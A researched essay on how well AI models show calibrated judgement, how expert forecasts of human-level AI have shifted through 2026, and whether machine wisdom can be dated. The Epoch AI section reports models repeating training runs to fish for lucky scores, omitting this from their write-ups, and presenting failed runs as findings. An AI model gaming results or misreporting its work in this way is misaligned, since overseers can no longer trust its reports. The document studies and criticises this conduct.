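
Akimitsu also asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it:

| How hard the model rated the clean problem | Correct without the passage | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but they were no more accurate on the problems they rated easiest than on the next-easiest group. The passage also lowered their accuracy most on the problems they rated easy. This is partly because a model that never solves a hard problem can't do any worse on it, and the pattern weakens when Akimitsu excludes those problems.

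The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Models rated the misleading versions slightly easier than the clean ones, by 0.18 points out of 10, a difference small enough that chance could fairly easily explain it. A difficulty rating is also a rougher measure than a stated probability. Akimitsu didn't give the problems to people, many of whom would surely have been misled by the same passages.

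It is therefore hard to say how much better calibrated newer models are. The forecasting results suggest progress, at least for models with a good research program around them. Akimitsu didn't set out to compare older models with newer ones, but the most accurate model he tested, Qwen3.7 Max, was also among those least affected by the passage. But the ability to reason at length, the main advance of the previous two years, did not detectably reduce the passage's effect. That is a concern for someone like Joan, whose messages are full of details that may not matter, such as what her brother said about the car. Models have also had trouble picking out the relevant facts in messy moral dilemmas.

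### Telling what matters in open-ended work

An economics problem comes with a question, but much other work also requires people to decide what to look into, which results to believe and when to stop. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean they could safely hand the task over to a model.

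Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six recent models reached that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from standard benchmarks. The models differ in something that affects the quality of open-ended work and that the benchmarks don't measure.

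The models' mistakes in research were mostly mistakes of judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This last fault is a reason to doubt that a model could become wiser by criticising its own advice, because it would need to recognise better advice in order to improve.

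*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both models averaged 65% in that round and did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgement.

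Epoch is one organisation grading work by its own standards, some of which, such as a preference for plain charts, are partly a matter of taste. AI performance is also improving. Hong and colleagues had to drop one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good in 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark was released.

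Owen and Bye (2026), also at Epoch, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They credit Sol's method with 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

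Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods came from.

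Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still scored below it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them by partly reconstructing the method, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The models evidently needed both the right idea and the judgement to tell which setbacks were worth working through.

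Fable 5's remark shows that the problem was not ignorance, and the records of both models' reasoning show that they recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. For Joan the distinction would hardly matter. If a machine managing her father's care tried several rotas and reported only the week in which he ate well, its knowledge that the other weeks had gone badly wouldn't help him. A wise agent has to act on what it knows about its own limits, and a calibration test can't show whether it will do so.

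### From a forecast to a decision

Psychologists and economists have many tests of whether people reason and choose consistently. In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected dozens of these for language models, covering logic, overconfidence, common biases and games. One measures whether a model will keep putting money into a failing project because it has already spent so much. They found that the models were highly rational overall, especially larger models, and more so in realistic situations than in abstract ones. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 2, which are now old, so current ones probably do better.

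Some of the tests are poor evidence about a machine. Several are questionnaires on which people describe how much they reflect or control their emotions, and a model's answers to those show as little as its answers on Ardelt's wisdom scale. The games are limited because the rational choice depends on what the players want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as the rational choice when the game is played once, which is correct if each player wants only the highest score for itself. A model that cooperates may be confused about the game, or it may be giving weight to the other player's losses, in which case many people would call cooperation the wiser choice.

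Forecasting contests also leave someone else to choose the goal, and their questions are easier to settle than Joan's. She wants to know how likely her father is to fall if he stays at home and how likely if he moves. Alexander puts such conditional forecasts first among the things researchers still need to test. They are hard to score, because once her father has moved, nobody can observe the year he would have had at home. Most contest questions also have an answer within months, as Good Judgment points out, while Joan may be choosing for the rest of her father's life.

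Suppose a model could nevertheless make these forecasts perfectly. It gives her father a 40% chance of a serious fall this year at home and a 15% chance in the care home, so moving him lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. If F is how bad a serious fall would be and H is how bad it would be for him to spend the year away from his own kitchen, and nothing else differs, moving is better only if:

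0.25 × F > H

In other words, a serious fall would have to be more than four times as bad as a year in the home. This helps Joan by turning a vague dread into a definite question, which she might never have reached alone. But she and her brother could accept both probabilities and still disagree about whether a broken hip is more than four times as bad as a year of unhappiness. Their father, who has said for years what he would rather risk, might disagree with both of them.

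## How expert estimates of human-level AI have shifted

Experts have said very little about when a machine might help a family like Joan's with such a disagreement, but much more about when AI will reach human level, meaning that it equals people across nearly all tasks. Most of their estimated dates have become earlier since 2022, but they also depend on the exact question, in one case by about seventy years.

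### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and asks about human-level AI in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 round. One version is about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines can do every occupation without help, better and at lower cost than people.

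In both versions, respondents must ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and "think feasibility, not adoption". If a machine could do everything a care worker does, better and for less money, care work would count as automatable even if Joan's father refused to let the machine into the house.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those invited, replied to the first round. All had published at one of two leading conferences. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) answered. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in *FAQ* (2025) that this rate is normal for such a large survey and that the people who replied were not an unusual group. One known bias is that researchers who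 took their first degree in Asia replied less often. They expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves:

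group's probability for year t = (p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t)) / n

The survey's headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be the date a typical respondent would give. If three people put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2040, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

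The group's estimated date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. That date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the third. The estimated dates for machines that can do every occupation were 2138, 2164 and 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change.

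The surveys also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry, and 32 of these questions appeared in both 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for those tasks moved by an average of only one year. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years to begin with, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the expected wait for machines that can do everything fell by about a third, a much bigger change proportionally. The researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI more than their predictions of what it would do next.

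### Why the two dates are so far apart

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is odd that the 2023 dates were 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it but suggest several possibilities.

One possible reason for the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research might give a later date for occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but it would explain most of it only if respondents expected a great deal of disruption.

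Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before estimating when all occupations would be fully automatable, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be, and to name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations, thinking more about physical work or estimating when employers would actually replace people.

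Perhaps jobs also seem to involve something that a list of tasks leaves out. It is fairly easy to imagine one machine that reminds Joan's father to take his pills, another that cooks and a third that lifts him out of the bath. Someone thinking about a carer's whole job may instead picture a morning when he won't take the pills, the toilet is blocked and Joan's brother is on the phone complaining, and a good carer has to know which to deal with first. If respondents had this in mind, the later date would partly reflect a belief that machines will acquire good judgement last.

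Their own answers count against that explanation. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). The category that includes social workers and clergy was not among the top five. Many of these researchers evidently thought that work like their own would be automated last, but mathematics has since become one of the things AI does best.

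A much smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two methods equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

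### Surveys with other definitions

Before the first AI Impacts survey, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. This is an easier standard than the AI Impacts standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2040 date is also earlier than the date in any AI Impacts survey, so expert estimates have not simply moved earlier over time.

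*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also used an easier standard. Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022 when it asked about every task. Respondents may therefore pay less attention to the details of a definition than survey designers hope, even though asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts enormously.

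People who choose to enter forecasting exercises give earlier dates. In an open survey about progress in 2025, the median forecast for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This milestone excludes physical work, and people who expect AI to move fast are probably more likely to take part in such surveys.

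The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about a method rather than a date in its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone could hold this view and still expect AGI soon if they thought a new method was close.

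The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). By comparison, AI Impacts told people to expect its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to take about 15 minutes.

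The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the expert median for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

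The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes before 2100. To find the year with an even chance overall, one has to solve:

0.80 × q = 0.50, so q = 0.625

q is the chance that it has happened by that year, assuming that it happens before 2100. 62.5% is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. The panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after AGI itself arrives.

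*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting a similar question, about what other panellists would say in 2030, as if it gave a plain probability. The institute then changed its report. The critique also mentions an earlier institute survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown some familiar risks for comparison. Few wording effects are that large, but this one is a reason to treat a ten-year difference between two surveys as small.

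### The forecasts of late 2026

The forecasts discussed most in autumn 2026 came from individuals and small groups. These forecasters explain their reasoning in more detail than survey respondents can, but they do not represent AI researchers as a whole.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, later pushed his forecast dates back, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. Early in 2026 he brought one of them forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That is when he expected an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group described its timelines as only slightly shorter than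 before.

Forecasts changed substantially on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All its authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It describes this second system as able to automate all white-collar work, so the system need not be able to do physical work.

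The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

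In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these updates are in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that many forecasters were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, the sudden shift in forecasts in November is poor evidence of how much the world changed that month.

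Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate hosted by Patel on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes him as having argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Fourteen years is shorter than that, so he may have shortened his estimate too, unless he was referring to different events.

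In the table, the figures for 2016 and 2022 include everyone who took the survey, though each question went to only some of them.

| Date asked | Source | Respondents | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 352 | All occupations are automatable | 2138 |
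| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | All occupations | 2164 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 1,714 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 774 | All occupations | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 264, including the superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
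| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Included above | The same | 2047 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | 6 authors | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | A small group | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | 1 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | 1 | Full automation | 2040 |

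The estimates in the table come from different people and concern different events, so they don't show that experts brought their dates forward by twenty years between May and November 2026. AI Impacts ran its fourth round in December 2024, and the institute's panel answered in the spring of 2026, before most of the developments that changed the forecasters' minds. AI researchers in general may have shifted their estimates just as far since then, but none of these surveys could have detected it.

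### Results in mathematics

Patel said AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2023 AI researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024 the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The institute's panel was only a little more optimistic in 2025, when it gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

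In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. The gap was small, at least in mathematics, which is a good reason to expect AI to do original work in other fields sooner than people thought.

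Mathematics suits AI unusually well because programs can check proofs. In AI research, a company can measure whether a new training method works, but one test may occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks. The two models tried by Epoch AI largely failed to invent such a method, which shows that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to AI research. Both were already behind the best models by November, though, so their failure doesn't show that AI will keep failing.

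### Faster research at one company

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest influence on their forecasts was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. As recently as August 2025, METR (2025) had surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about such an acceleration as a future possibility.

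From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. This fits a calculation in which AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Suppose that half of a research project is people's work and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. If people work 1.7 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project goes only about 1.26 times as fast:

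1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.7) ≈ 1.26

With an even split, people would have to work almost six times as fast to make the whole project 1.7 times as fast. The split is only an illustration, but it shows why the estimate made such an impression.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when AI could replace the researchers entirely. Extending recent trends in several simple ways gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their more detailed model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. It gave a later date when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because growth since May was less steep than the model would otherwise have assumed.

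These methods rely on much of the same evidence. Most start from METR's estimate, from figures that Anthropic published about itself, or from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. If those inputs are too high, most of the dates are too early. METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of only about 1.2.

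In August, even the most aggressive version of the detailed model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They may be right that a surprise this large should move the dates a long way, but it should also make people less confident in the model that produces the new dates.

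Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trends behind many early forecasts. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which measure the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Naam compared estimates based on this trend, at an 80% success rate, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated time horizon of 40 hours could do little more than an hour of the work that people at OpenAI actually need. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

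This is a strong objection to forecasts that infer abilities directly from benchmark scores, and it agrees with what Epoch AI found when it graded models on its own research. It is a weaker objection to METR's report on Anthropic, which concerns the actual pace of research. A model that can reliably do only an hour's work at a time might still speed up a laboratory a great deal if it does thousands of such tasks a day and people check the results.

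### Pretraining loss

A third reason appeared only after most of the November forecasts, so it cannot have caused them. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

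That is surprising because of how loss normally behaves. Researchers have found that it roughly follows a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is a floor that no model can get below. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computation would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the last and reduces the loss by less, so progress should slow down. A sevenfold acceleration suggests that OpenAI found much better methods, perhaps with help from AI, and also used more computation.

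The record comes from one company and one kind of text, and better methods of predicting code may do less for other subjects. Lower loss also doesn't improve any particular ability at a known rate, so a model might predict the next line of a program far better than its predecessor and still choose the wrong experiment to run. A faster fall over less than a year doesn't show that the faster pace will continue. Even so, this evidence is harder to dismiss than employees' reports of how much AI helps them, because the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

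### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the thinking behind most of these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. New methods first have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's major effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

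Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, similarly told the Irish Examiner that having a superintelligent computer for military work would not mean one could integrate it into strategic documents compiled over twenty years.

Much of this argument is about adoption, which AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to ignore. Lifland and Narayanan could therefore both be partly right. A machine might be able to manage the care of Joan's father in 2029, while the insurers, the local authority and the family take until 2045 to allow it. But the argument is a weaker reason to doubt early dates for automating AI research, because AI companies adopt their own tools quickly and need nobody's permission.

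Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far exceed people at some tasks, however capable it becomes, because the world limits how well anyone can do them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. By the summer of 2026, bots had matched professional forecasters, which is consistent with that prediction, but it would fail if the bots improved much further. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, judgement about people's lives may have a similar limit, since nobody can know much about how Joan's father would feel after a year in a home.

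### Whether any survey asked about wisdom

None of these surveys included a question about when a machine would be wise. The closest item in their list of tasks is giving good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. That takes some judgement about evidence, but it doesn't require choosing between goals. In 2024, AI Impacts ran a separate essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes.

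The question about every task, read literally, covers part of wisdom. Social workers are paid to advise families and manage old people's care, and a machine that did both better than human workers would do much of what a wise agent does. The question doesn't cover living wisely, because that isn't work one person does for another. It also doesn't prompt respondents to think about advice, so someone who pictures laboratories, factories and offices may give a date that ignores it.

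The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves more room for a gap between AGI and human wisdom. A system only has to do 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. It could handle a social worker's records, letters and benefit claims but fail at the remaining tenth, which might include deciding when to override a frightened old man's wishes.

In the same survey, the institute asked how AI would affect people's ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Of its experts, 58.3% expect people to get better, compared with 36.9% of the public, while 39% of the public expect people to get worse. These answers don't show whether respondents expect wise machines. A model with no judgement of its own could help Joan decide by working out how long her father's savings will last, and a very wise one might make her worse at deciding if she came to rely on it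 for every decision.

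## How to estimate when machines could match human wisdom

No survey has asked when a machine will be wise, so an estimate has to start from forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It then has to add the lag between human-level AI and a machine that is wise in some stated sense. The lag could be zero, or negative if wisdom comes first. Nobody has measured it, but AI forecasts have a track record.

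### The record of AI forecasts

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Dates fifty years apart were common. It was also common to predict that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

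The paper concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column supposedly marking experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example by using a model or relying on authority. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

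| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The prediction "about twenty years" remains common in every group but the last, which makes the record hard to judge. It was wrong in 1970, but in 2010 it meant around 2030, which several forecasters now think is about right. If AI does arrive then, the 2010 prediction will deserve little credit, because people were giving the same answer forty years earlier.

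Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023) scored 32 of them from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, about six years on. By his reckoning, the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long or to arrive 1.5 times as fast. Giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace. They were worse at judging which tasks would come first. The median respondent expected machines to fold laundry as well as a person by about 2022 and to write good Python code by about 2026, but machines learned to write the code first. In general, AI advanced faster than the researchers expected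 in text and programming and more slowly in games and robotics.

The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher thought it would take 50 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals. In 2023 Grace and colleagues got an estimate of 22 years, and AI was doing it within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar miss in a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025.

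Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished grind, which takes work and money and which project managers can schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected a result of this kind to take decades longer.

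Armstrong and Sotala were right that such an event is hard to date. But the result also suggests that insight can become more like grind when a machine can make a huge number of attempts and a program can check each one. If so, forecasters should expect more early surprises in fields where a program can check the attempts than in fields where it can't, such as advice about ageing parents.

Moving every date earlier in response to all this would be a mistake, because the people in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

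### Who answers, and what a median hides

People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, and more likely to answer when asked for a prediction. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection makes experts' predictions too early by something like decades, and that the effect is stronger among those who work on AGI. It also expects early predictions to be published more often than late ones.

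In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average chance of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters should have less of the enthusiasm that draws people into AI, yet the experts were closer on these questions. Selection for enthusiasm may still bias the experts' dates, but we can't infer from that which group is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks, so a forecaster's record is little help in choosing whose long-term views to trust. A group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the medians did not beat simply extending the current trend.

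A median also omits most of the information needed for an estimate. Suppose half of a group is nearly sure that human-level AI will arrive around 2030, and the other half is nearly sure it will arrive around 2080. A few extra answers on one side could move the median by decades, though hardly anyone in the group expects human-level AI to arrive between those dates. To estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2035, it is more useful to know that half the group expects it by then.

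Researchers' answers vary widely. In the 2023 survey, the group that gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so an arrival that early would be surprising but wouldn't refute their forecast. They didn't seem to realise how much they disagreed, since only 10% thought their own view differed "a lot" from a typical researcher's. Medians can also move quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2016 researchers expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, but by 2019 the date was 2034. Forecasts that can shift by 25 years in three years should be given wide margins of error.

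### Why wisdom is harder to date

A program can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no such test for whether a machine is wise. One person might accept that machine wisdom has arrived when a model gives someone better advice than a stranger would, and another only when a machine can replace an ethics committee. These events could be many years apart, and two forecasters who give the same date may be predicting different things.

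Even with an agreed threshold, it could take decades to find out whether a machine had reached it. Joan will learn within a year or two how her father gets on, but other decisions take much longer to judge. Suppose that in 2027 her niece asks a model whether to give up medicine and run her partner's family farm. She may be happy with the choice at 35, bitter about it at 45 and happy with it again at 60, when the model that advised her will be long out of use.

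There are therefore two dates to estimate, one for when a machine becomes wise and a later one for when people have good evidence that it has. For example, a machine might match a good counsellor in 2030 without anyone being able to show it until 2045.

Armstrong and Sotala summarised earlier research showing that experts judge well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts, when there is some objective way to analyse it, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. In 2012, predicting when human-level AI would arrive failed nearly all of these conditions. It meets a few more now, because so many milestones have passed that forecasters can see where they went wrong. Predicting when machines could match human wisdom still meets almost none of them.

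### Attempts to make wisdom testable

One way to improve these estimates is to define wisdom so that someone can test for it. AI Impacts ran an essay competition in 2024 partly for this purpose. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt proposed a working definition of wisdom as thinking that is "good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of being smart but not wise is a plan in which every step follows cleverly from the last, but which defeats its own purpose. A care plan for Joan's father might fail this way if it saved enough money for him to live at home for ten more years but left him with nobody to talk to.

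The definition is less helpful when people disagree about whether there was an error, as Joan's family might about the care home.

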